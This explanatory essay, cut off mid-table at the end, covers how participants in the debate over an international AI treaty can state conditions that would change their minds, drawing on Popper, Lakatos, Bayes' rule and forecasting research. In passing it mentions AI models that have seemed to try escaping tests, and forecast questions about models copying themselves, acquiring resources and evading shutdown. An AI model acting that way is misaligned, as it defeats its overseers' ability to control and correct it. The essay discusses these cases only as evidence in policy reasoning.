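# What would change your mind about an AI treaty? Standards for a well-formed answer

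## What a mind-change condition is and why people are asked for one

Several campaign groups, researchers and politicians want governments to agree on binding international limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence. Some want a treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Others oppose such limits, either outright or for now. Each side asks the other what would change its mind. Many of the answers are hard to use because nobody could tell afterwards whether the event they describe had happened.

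Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, ends with a request for a mind-change condition. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. The host, Jon Bateman, asked him what "indicators to tip them from a maybe to a yes" a half-persuaded listener should watch for in the coming years. Soares named AIs that do more on their own initiative and can keep working on a hard task for a long time. He also warned against getting "frog-boiled", or growing used to each small step without noticing how much has changed overall. He said a listener who sees such AIs should re-evaluate and go back to the arguments in his book.

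That is a fair way to end a podcast, and Bateman had asked about the listener's mind, not Soares's own. But a listener would struggle to act on the answer without knowing how hard the task must be or how long the period. One person might count a model that works alone for an afternoon, while another might wait for one that works alone for a month. In March 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, pressed supporters of a pause on the same kind of gap. He asked what "specific metric or objective" would have to be satisfied if the United States and China agreed to a pause, and who would decide. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) relays his questions from the blog Marginal Revolution.

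### The parts of a condition

A mind-change condition is an advance statement of an observation that would lead its author to reverse a stance. Written in full, it has five parts. The third column gives an invented example, and the last column shows what Soares offered the listener.

| Part | What it settles | An invented example | The answer in Bateman and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What has to happen | An AI model copies itself, unasked, onto computers its developer does not control | AIs do hard tasks on their own initiative |
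| Threshold | How much of it is enough | The copy runs for seven days | "Tricky stuff", over "a long period" |
| Date | By when | Before 1 January 2029 | None |
| Judge | Whose word decides | The UK AI Security Institute, in a public report | The listener |
| Resulting stance | What the author will then do | Support a treaty that caps the size of training runs | Look at the arguments again |

People tend to leave out the date and the stance they would take if the condition were met. A condition with no date can never fail, because it might still come true later. If the author hasn't said what their new stance would be, they can agree that the event happened and was important without changing their position.

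An entry condition is an observation that would lead a sceptic to support a limit. An exit condition is an observation that would lead an advocate to lift a limit or stop asking for one. Bateman wanted something like an entry condition for his listener, and Ball wanted an exit condition from the advocates. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the pause supporter proposes both kinds. A red line would start a pause, and "green lines" are the control schemes both governments would need to see before winding it down.

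### What the two camps want

Advocates, here, are people who favour a binding international limit, pause or prohibition on advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MIRI has drafted a treaty. Its first article would forbid signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, and a later one would allow narrow military strikes on facilities that develop it if all else fails (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, outlined the technical terms to Greenberg (2026) in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*. The United States and China would begin by banning any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitoring those between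 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The halt would last until people had a "radically better understanding" of how to build such systems safely, and existing chatbots would keep running in the meantime.

Sceptics oppose such limits, at least for now, and their reasons vary more than the advocates' do. Ball explained his in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and Ball expects any workable definition to include systems that would do a great deal of good. He also thinks researchers must build at least large parts of such a system to learn whether it is safe. A ban would therefore leave the research to one licensed group, perhaps a cartel of governments, which he considers dangerous in itself. He would rather let courts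 handle harms as they appear and let standards develop from experience. Other sceptics accept the aim but doubt that China would sign a treaty or comply with it.

### Belief and stance

A stance is a position on what should be done, unlike a belief, which is about what is true. People often switch between the two when they say what would change their minds, which makes them seem to concede more than they do.

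Introducing an interview with Ball in December 2025, Wiblin reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons research as a real threat. Ball nonetheless opposes most strict controls. Asked to reconcile these positions, he told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in" to a poor arrangement. New evidence that superintelligence is close should therefore hardly change his stance, because he has already taken that into account. Evidence that a control regime could be undone later might change it more.

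Bourgon shows the same gap from the other side. He told Greenberg that on some days he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 75% or more, and on others at 25%. Both figures are unacceptable to him, as is anything approaching double digits, so his estimate can fall by two-thirds without changing his stance. A person's reversal threshold is the probability of harm at which their stance switches, given the costs and benefits they assign. Bourgon's is evidently below 10%, so a critic would not win him over by arguing that the risk is only 30%.

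People can also agree about the danger but disagree about what is feasible. According to Bourgon, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos that he would like to go more slowly, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the two of them could probably agree to be careful but that China would not stop. For someone with that objection, the condition to name would be a credible Chinese offer with inspections, which requires no discovery about AI.

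### Where the demand comes from

The idea that a serious person should be able to say what would prove them wrong owes most to Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934) he proposed that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He started from the fact that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He therefore held that a scientific theory's content lies in what it rules out.

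Popper asked for more than a forbidden event, though. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) reconstructs his view as having two further requirements. The statement that could refute a theory must be about a particular place and time, such as "there is a planet in region k". There must also be a technique, available and accepted at the time, for deciding whether the statement is true. The observation in a mind-change condition comes from the first requirement, and the judge comes from the second.

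Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, also turned the logic into a rule of conduct. In his summary of Popper, intellectual honesty consists in "specifying precisely the conditions" under which one would give up a position, rather than in trying to entrench it. He adds that Marxists and Freudians refuse to specify any, and that for Popper this refusal is the mark of their dishonesty. People arguing about AI now make the same demand of each other, almost word for word. Lakatos's summary appears on the second page of a paper, and he spends the next several pages attacking the simple version of the doctrine.

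The British philosopher Antony Flew applied the same demand to religion. In "Theology and Falsification" (1950) he retold a parable by John Wisdom about two explorers who find flowers growing in a jungle clearing. One believes that a gardener tends the plot. They keep watch and see nobody. They then put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but still find no one, so the believer decides that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and feels no shocks. Flew asked how this gardener differs from an imaginary one. He thought that a bold claim can be qualified again and again until it asserts nothing, and he ended by asking religious believers what event they would count as disproving God's love or existence.

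Two replies to Flew are still relevant. R. M. Hare answered that some convictions are not testable claims. He imagined a student who is certain that all dons want to murder him and who sees every kindness from a don as cunning. Hare called such an outlook a "blik". He added that sane people have bliks too, such as a driver's trust in the steel of the steering, and that it matters a great deal which ones a person has. Basil Mitchell conceded more to Flew. In his example, a member of a wartime resistance talks for one night with a stranger and becomes convinced that the stranger secretly commands the resistance. Later he sees the stranger in police uniform, handing over patriots. The partisan admits that this counts against his trust, and it troubles him, but he keeps trusting the stranger and cannot say beforehand exactly how much evidence would make him stop.

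Mitchell's partisan is probably the most common type of person in the argument over AI. He is honest, has a reason for his trust that outsiders lack, and accepts that evidence can count against it. But he cannot say how much evidence would change his mind, and anyone who has to decide whether to follow him needs to know that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and Soares's co-author, gave a harder answer in a September 2025 *New York Times* interview, reprinted by DT Next. The interviewer asked whether advances in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, might offer better ways to control them. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the last 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories, and that one might as well ask a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about "rocks falling off cliffs". The comparison has some merit, since a well-founded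 theory should not come into question with each new result. But a physicist could immediately name an observation that would shake the belief, such as a rock that stayed in the air. Yudkowsky's comparison needs an equivalent for AI, and he did not give one in his reply.

### Why a failed prediction seldom settles the matter

The main difficulty with Popper's demand is older than Popper. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, pointed out in 1906 that nobody tests a theory alone. To get from a theory T to a prediction O, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions A, about the instruments, the starting conditions and the absence of outside interference. The logic then runs:

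(T and A) implies O. O does not occur. Therefore T is false, or A is false.

Scientists can't tell from logic alone whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, but there was none, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

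Lakatos illustrates the point with a radio telescope. Suppose that Jodrell Bank, the British observatory, reports positions for some distant satellites that contradict the best theory of gravity. Physicists could give up either that theory or the theory of radio-optics on which the telescope depends. Lakatos writes that they have to decide which theory to test and which to rely on in testing it. He also separates refutation from rejection. Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but physicists rejected it only once they had Einstein's. Naive falsificationism treats refutation and rejection as the same, and it fits history poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains his objection that it would class too many good scientists as irrational for clinging to hypotheses they should have recognised as dead.

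Both camps in the AI dispute can protect their views in the same way. Suppose an advocate predicts that the next generation of models will pursue goals nobody gave them, and the models then behave well in every test. The prediction depended on the auxiliary assumption that tests would reveal such goals, which Bourgon already doubts. He told Greenberg that many present safety methods look like "papering over the behaviors" with no means of checking inside the model, so good behaviour need not trouble him. Now suppose a model in a laboratory tries to escape. Even Soares grants, in Bateman and Soares, that models that have seemed to do this may have been playing a role, and a sceptic can say the same of each new case.

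Both doubts are reasonable, but together they leave almost no model behavior, good or bad, that both camps would have to accept as evidence. The only way around this is to settle the auxiliary assumptions early, by saying which test one would trust before anyone has run it. A mind-change condition is best understood as a public decision of this kind, in which the author chooses which belief to give up if the result contradicts what they expected.

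Lakatos instead proposed judging a whole research programme over time, rather than a single theory at a single moment. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. These adjustments are legitimate, and a programme may reasonably survive many failures. A programme is progressive if each adjustment predicts something new and some of these predictions come true, as the prediction of Neptune did. It is degenerating if its adjustments only explain past failures and predict nothing new.

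Lakatos's standard suits the AI debate better than a search for one decisive event. Advocates who push back their date for dangerous AI, or sceptics who raise the bar for what would worry them, have not lost the argument by doing so. One can ask whether the revised view predicted anything surprising that then happened. The weakness is that Lakatos set no time limit. He allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, and Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no deadline rules nothing out. Physicists could safely leave the puzzle of Mercury's orbit unsolved for more than fifty years, but Bourgon doubts that there are even ten or twenty years in which to build up an agreement on AI.

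### Why nobody can falsify a policy

Unlike Popper's example "All planets move in ellipses," the claim "Governments should prohibit superintelligence" rules out nothing that anyone could observe, which makes it harder to say what would change someone's mind. The claim is the conclusion of an argument with premises about how likely the harm is, about what matters and who may impose a risk on whom, and about whether a prohibition would work. Evidence bears on the first and last premises but not on the values in the second, and a person can give up one premise and still hold the conclusion because of the others.

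For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that stays in force until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In the debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark, who speaks for the statement, described why different people had signed. Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior US military officer, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders did not want workers to end up living on handouts. Religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A reliable method of controlling superintelligence would address Mullen's concern but not Bannon's or Sanders's, and it might make the religious leaders' worry worse, since more companies would then go ahead with development.

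Ball's side of that debate has the same structure. He put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% without regulation. But they disagree about more than these probabilities. Ball fears tyranny most, and he thinks licensing makes it more likely. If his 0.01% became 5%, he would still weigh the risk of tyranny against the risk of takeover.

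A mind-change condition for a stance is closer to a promise than to a refutation. The person says that, given their current values and if a treaty still looks workable, a particular observation would be enough to change their mind. Someone who sees that observation and doesn't change their mind has made no logical error, but they have either broken their word or owe an account of which other premise changed. This is a weaker standard than Popper wanted for physics, but it is much more than most participants in the dispute have offered, and it lets outsiders hold a person to what they said.

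How much a given observation ought to move a belief is a question for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Whether a condition is any good as a public commitment depends on four standards:

- It should be specific, so that people who disagree about AI can still agree on whether the event took place.
- Outsiders should be able to check it without relying on the author's word.
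- It should resolve before the harm in dispute becomes irreversible, whether that harm is an AI beyond control or, as Ball fears, a bad regime that nobody can dismantle.
- It should face the same tests whichever side offers it.

No single work seems to set out all four standards. The first two trace back, through the rules forecasters write to settle their questions, to Popper's idea of a forbidden observation and an accepted technique for checking it. The third comes from decision theory, where information that arrives after a choice has no value for making it. The fourth is an ordinary rule of fair argument, and it is the standard that people who ask the question most often forget to apply to themselves.

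## What probability theory requires of such a condition

Anyone who says that an event would change their mind is claiming, even if they never think in numbers, that the event is more likely if they are wrong than if they are right. From this claim, one can work out how much more likely the event must be to justify reversing their stance, and what they must conclude if it never happens.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

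Call the claim in dispute H, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and call the event E. P(H) is the probability that someone gives the claim today. P(H|E) is the probability they should give it once they learn that E has happened. Bayes' rule connects the two most simply in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3:

new odds on H = old odds on H × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

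The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. A ratio of 3 raises a probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 2.9% (odds of 3 to 99).

The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the evidence if AI is dangerous by its probability if AI is safe, and people tend to look only at the first number. When a model tries to escape from a test, an advocate may say that the theory of dangerous AI predicted this, and may be right. A sceptic who thinks the model was only playing a role considers the attempt nearly as likely if AI is safe, and so should barely change their mind. Both agree about what happened but disagree about how surprising it would be if AI were safe.

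### What follows if the event never comes

Before anyone knows whether E will happen, P(H) has to equal the average of the two beliefs the person could end up with, each counted according to its chance:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The right-hand side only splits the probability of H between the case where E happens and the case where it doesn't. Subtracting P(H) from both sides gives the form in the Alignment Forum's entry on the rule:

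P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] = −P(not E) × [P(H|not E) − P(H)]

If the event would make a belief more probable, its absence must make the belief less probable, and the two changes, each weighted by its probability, sum to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but statisticians knew it earlier. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein.

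Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches. Fleeing after being denounced counted as proof of a woman's guilt, but so did staying, because the devil was said to have held her back. A spectator at one trial would hear only one of these arguments, but Spee heard both and could see that nothing the woman did would have counted in her favour.

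An advocate makes the same mistake if they treat a model's bad behaviour as alarming and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something, because the two results can't both be grounds for more worry. They can consistently call good behaviour weak evidence of safety if they already thought bad behaviour unlikely, since a small, nearly certain fall in worry can balance a large, improbable rise. A sceptic likewise can't take comfort from each year without a disaster while planning to explain away any disaster that occurs.

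Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, supply two numerical examples. Their study for the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view of a larger question, which in this case was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In one example a forecaster at 25% would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. In the other, a forecaster at 1% would rise to 3.37% or drop to 0.41%. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, and both sums come out:

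0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25.0%

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1.0%

The agreement is not evidence that forecasters reason well, because participants in the study gave only three of the four probabilities. The researchers calculated the fourth, the probability that would follow a "no".

### When a person may expect to change their mind

Even under this rule, a belief can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) describes someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly capable and whose overall estimate of doom is 42%. Those figures are consistent if, for instance, the person would move to 50% on seeing such a model and to 10% otherwise. They then have an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the average of their possible future estimates is still 42%.

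Carlsmith notes that nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise, the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed their present one, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. One of the sceptical forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study encountered this limit during a call. They had put the risk at 0.000001%, then said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events of the next seven years would change their forecast, and that it would almost certainly go up. "Then the obvious occurred to me," they wrote, and they multiplied the forecast by ten.

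A person's estimate can rise steadily without any error. Someone who expects AI progress to stall, and who fears the worst if it doesn't, should become a little more worried each year that it continues. The LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objects to telling such people to jump straight to the end of the trend. Yudkowsky has described learning about a subject and realising that almost any fact would have moved him the same way. A puzzled reader wrote in *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* that this "smelled like a violation" of Yudkowsky's own law. It would be a violation if he had expected his view to change and had not changed it in advance. But he was describing an earlier mistake, and saying that he should have changed his view sooner is consistent with the law.

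### From a changed belief to a changed stance

So far all this concerns belief. A simple model of the stance is that a person should support a limit on AI when

P(H) × L > C

where L is the harm that the limit would avert if a catastrophe were otherwise on its way, and C is what the limit costs, including delayed medicines and any power that governments might abuse. Dividing by L gives the reversal threshold:

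reversal threshold = C / L

Someone who thinks the averted harm is twenty times the cost has a threshold of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach it, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to the threshold odds divided by their present odds. Assuming a 5% threshold, the two forecasters compare as follows.

| | Forecaster at 1% | Forecaster at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Stance now | Opposes a limit | Supports a limit |
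| Present odds | 1 to 99 | 1 to 3 |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach 5% | 5.2 | 1/6.3 |
| Likelihood ratio if the event happens | 3.5 | 1/5.0 |
| Belief afterwards | 3.37% | 6.2% |
| Stance afterwards | Opposes a limit | Supports a limit |

One forecaster would more than triple their estimate and the other would cut theirs by three-quarters. These are large updates, but neither forecaster would change sides. If the events don't happen, both move further from the threshold. Both cruxes therefore fail as answers to "what would change your mind about a treaty?", although each is an honest answer to a question about risk.

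The result depends on the 5% threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the forecaster at 25% would switch, and with a threshold of 2%, the forecaster at 1% would. No single threshold makes both switch. So without knowing the threshold, a reader who hears that somebody would be "much less worried" can't tell what that person would then do.

Few people state a threshold, but some reveal one indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the study, quotes a participant from the sceptical group who wanted "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. That person's threshold for a strong response is evidently below 1%, so a low estimate of the risk does not make them an opponent of limits. Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, whose estimates in their debate were about 0.01% and over 90%, are much further from any middling threshold. If both had a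 threshold of 5%, which neither has said, Ball would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 530 to reach it and Tegmark would need about 1/170, and hardly any single event provides evidence that strong.

Carlsmith's ceiling is also different for the two camps. A sceptic at 1% with a threshold of 5% can give at most a 20% chance of ever reaching it, because that is a fivefold rise. An advocate at 25% can consistently give up to a 79% chance of falling to 5%, as long as the other 21% of paths lead to near certainty of disaster. The ceiling therefore doesn't excuse an advocate who can name only far-fetched exit conditions. But a sceptic's entry condition has to be something the sceptic thinks fairly unlikely, and critics shouldn't treat that alone as evasion.

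### How much a condition is worth

A condition can be too unlikely to be of use, and value of information is a way to measure this. It is how far a person should expect the answer to a question to move their belief, with each possible answer weighted by its chance. One could count the movement in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their building block is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For a new belief p and an old belief q about a yes-or-no question, it is

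KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. For a crux C, the value of information is then

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(H|C), P(H)) + P(not C) × KL(P(H|not C), P(H))

A question has zero value if its answer would leave the belief unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, gives the example of "Eve", who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and would still put it at 3% after a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

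The most informative question anyone could ask is whether H itself is true. Its value is the whole of the person's present uncertainty, which mathematicians call entropy:

maximum VOI = −P(H) × log P(H) − (1 − P(H)) × log(1 − P(H))

A person who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to lose, so the maximum value a question can have for them is low. *Conditional Trees*, a companion study (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), describes a hypothetical man who puts the risk at one in a million. He can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that would raise his estimate to 0.1%. To compare people fairly, both studies divide a question's value by the person's maximum and report a percentage. The crux of the forecaster at 25% has a value of 0.0127 out of a possible 0.244, or about 5%. For the forecaster at 1%, the value is only 0.0023 out of a possible 0.0243, so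 the crux would settle more than 9% of their uncertainty.

The next table puts that crux beside two invented conditions for the same forecaster at 1%, again with a threshold of 5%.

| Condition | Chance of happening | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Share of maximum value | Would it reverse the stance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crux above | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.5% | No |
| A dramatic event | 0.01% | 50% | 0.995% | 0.3% | Yes |
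| A moderate event | 10% | 6% | 0.44% | 14% | Yes |

The dramatic event commits its author to very little, although it sounds like the boldest commitment. The author promises to go from 1% to 50% if it happens, which takes a likelihood ratio of 99. But they think it has one chance in ten thousand of happening, and if it doesn't happen they will only go from 1% to 0.995%, so nobody is likely to learn much by waiting. People seem to propose conditions like this when asked. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed experts to collect such events, noticed a tendency to propose dramatic and improbable ones, and suspected that their own interview technique had encouraged it.

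An improbable condition can still be useful, because if the event occurs, everybody knows what the person who set the condition promised. But it can't be the only condition that person offers.

A government deciding about a treaty wants to know how much evidence would improve its decision, which is different from how far the evidence would move its beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out an older measure of this improvement. It is the value of the best act after each possible result, averaged over the results, minus the value of the best act available now. If the same act is best whatever the result, the evidence is worth nothing to the decision. By this measure, both of Rosenberg and colleagues' illustrative cruxes score zero at a threshold of 5%. If the limit imposes a loss of 5 units and averts a loss of 100, the moderate event in the table is worth 0.1 of a unit and the dramatic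 one 0.0045.

### Questions that would bring two people together

Value of discrimination measures how far a question should narrow the gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues first measure how far apart the two are now, adding the divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

They then work out the same distance for the case where C happens and the case where it doesn't:

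VOD = D now − [g × D if C happens + (1 − g) × D if C doesn't happen]

Here g is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. The researchers get it by multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square root. A positive result means the two should expect to end up closer together, while a negative one means the answer will probably drive them apart.

In one worked case from the study, a sceptic under the alias Blake starts at 0.20% and a worried expert called Yael at 22.9%. The question is whether testers will find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Blake gives this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which makes g about 22%. If it happens, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap grows. If it doesn't, they go to 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap shrinks. On the logarithmic scale their distance falls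 from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%. In plain percentage points the average gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 21.48, having applied the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points.)

Whichever way the question resolves, Yael stays far above a 5% threshold and Blake stays far below it. Their beliefs would move slightly closer together, but they would still vote on opposite sides.

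The same pair shows why each camp can sincerely tell the other to wait for the evidence. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves that under fairly standard conditions a person expects better information to bring someone else's average belief closer to their own. Blake should expect Yael's probability for the event to fall, on average, from 22.9% to 21.1%, and Yael should expect Blake's to rise from 0.200% to 0.204%. Either of them would therefore say "You'll come round when you see the evidence" anyway, so saying it commits them to nothing.

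### Objections to the arithmetic

The obvious objection is that nobody has these numbers in their head. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay by a forecaster at Metaculus and Rajashree Agrawal, accepts that almost everybody finds it hard to state beliefs as probabilities. In its example, an expert says 10%, then thinks through one related event and finds that the answers imply 13%. The essay treats the mismatch as a discovery about what the expert believes. That is reasonable for a gap of three points, but less reassuring for the forecaster who began at 0.000001% and later raised the estimate by another factor of ten "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A likelihood ratio of 5.2 means little when the forecaster's estimate can shift by more than that with so little reason.

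Coherence is easier to achieve than precision. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts for impossible combinations, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe alongside a 10% chance of an event that would make catastrophe 50% likely. After they asked people to revise the impossible ones, only six remained. They note that random guesses would sometimes produce a coherent set too.

A mind-change condition usually needs only a rough likelihood ratio, so a person can work with a range of probabilities. A sceptic who puts the risk between 0.5% and 2% needs a likelihood ratio of between 2.6 and 10.5 to reach 5%, depending on where in that range they start. An event they judge at least eleven times likelier in a dangerous world than in a safe one would therefore be enough from any starting point in the range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET,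 also moves away from single figures and combines experts' views into separate measures of belief and plausibility.

Correlated evidence causes more trouble. If two events each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and are independent once one knows whether H is true, their ratios multiply to 9 and raise a person's probability of H from 1% to 8.3%. If the second event follows automatically from the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 2.9%. A person with a threshold of 5% would therefore change their stance in the first case but not the second. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its cruxes are presumably linked and that it doesn't know how strongly. For example, a world where testers find power-seeking models is also more likely to be one where AI writes and deploys other AI. McCaslin and colleagues began to address this by asking forecasters about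 combinations of four questions at once.

Small pieces of evidence also add up. Ten independent observations with a ratio of only 1.2 each multiply to 6.2, enough to move the forecaster at 1% above 5%, though none of them would seem worth naming in advance. This is the arithmetic behind Nate Soares's warning about getting "frog-boiled". Someone who expects evidence to arrive this way could instead say they will switch if, for example, six of ten listed events happen by a certain date. They would have to choose the list carefully, because six reports of the same laboratory result count as one event.

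Refining P(H) does not help when a stance rests on something else. L in the inequality includes the chance that the limit would work. With a cost of 5 and a possible catastrophe of 100, someone who is sure that a treaty would hold has a threshold of 5%. If they think it has an even chance of holding, their threshold is 10%. If they give it less than one chance in twenty, the threshold is above 100%, and they should oppose the treaty even if they are certain of catastrophe. Sceptics who doubt that China would comply may be in this position.

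One event can also shift both sides of the inequality. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new AI regulation might itself lower the risk but also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough for governments to act. A forecaster could therefore be more worried after such a law passed without thinking the law harmful. An advocate might treat the same law as a reason to stop asking for a treaty.

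Some people would reject the inequality, as the religious leaders concerned with human dignity might. A person who thinks no company may gamble with other people's lives without their consent may not care whether the odds are 1% or 10%. That objection at least comes with an observable condition for changing the person's mind, such as a referendum. Ball's worry about tyranny does fit the model because it enters through C, so evidence that governments give up emergency powers would lower his threshold.

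## The first two standards: specific wording and independent observation

Bayes' rule assumes that everyone will know whether the event happened. In arguments about AI they often won't, because the wording could cover several different events or because the proof is on a company's servers. Specific wording fixes the first problem, and independent observation fixes the second.

### Two strangers and a full record

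A condition is specific if two strangers, each given its text and a complete record of what happened, would agree on whether it was met without talking to each other. They have to be strangers because the author's friends would fill gaps in the wording with what they know about the author. Assuming a complete record limits the test to the wording. Whether anyone could actually get that record falls under the second standard, independent observation.

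Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis at Stanford, imagined a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred without first asking what the questioner meant. Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) recommends this "clarity test" to make sure "we know what we are talking about". In his later teaching, the clairvoyant also knew everything past and present but had no judgment. That restriction matters most for AI. The clairvoyant could report that a model rented forty servers at three in the morning, but could not judge whether this was alarming.

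The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for US intelligence, took up the idea as the "clairvoyance test". The forecasting site Metaculus now asks people who submit questions to pass it. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* list a few questions that struggle to pass, including "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" That question struggles because nobody has said how to tell one type of AI goal from another. Metaculus addresses such problems with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. These should define every term, leave little room for discretion and cover what happens if a data source stops publishing. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which seems a reasonable limit for a mind-change condition too.

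Without such rules, a person whose prediction fails can avoid admitting it in many ways. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%. They also describe two standard defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. An advocate can use either defence about a disaster that never came, and a sceptic can use either about a promised safety breakthrough. A prediction rules out both defences if it states a threshold for what counts as the event and a date by which it must happen.

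Loose wording also weakens the evidence itself. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 2% chance if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 20, enough to take someone from 1% to about 17%. Now suppose the wording is so loose that whoever gives the verdict gets it wrong one time in ten, in either direction. The chance of hearing "yes" becomes:

If AI is dangerous: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

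If AI is safe: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

The ratio drops to 3.6, and the same person moves from 1% to only 3.5%. With a reversal threshold of 5%, they won't change sides on an unclear verdict, though they would have on a clear one. Most of the drop comes from false alarms, because the real event is so rare in the safe world that mistaken reports of it outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

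Writing a definition down doesn't guarantee agreement. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the bet went to an arbiter.

A costlier case followed the American seizure of Nicolás Maduro from his compound in Caracas in January 2026. Traders on the betting site Polymarket had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. As Quartz reported, Polymarket ruled that it had not, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country, and one trader called the ruling "plainly absurd". Everybody knew what the soldiers had done, but they disagreed about what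 the government had intended, which a clairvoyant could not settle without using judgment. Conditions about AI often use words that also depend on intent, as when a model *tries* to escape, *seeks* power or *deceives* its developer.

### Rewriting "AI shows dangerous autonomy"

Suppose a sceptic says, "I'd support a treaty if AI showed dangerous autonomy." The table turns this into a usable condition one part at a time. For each stage, the right-hand column gives a point that two strangers could still argue about.

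| Added at this stage | What the strangers could still dispute |
|---|---|
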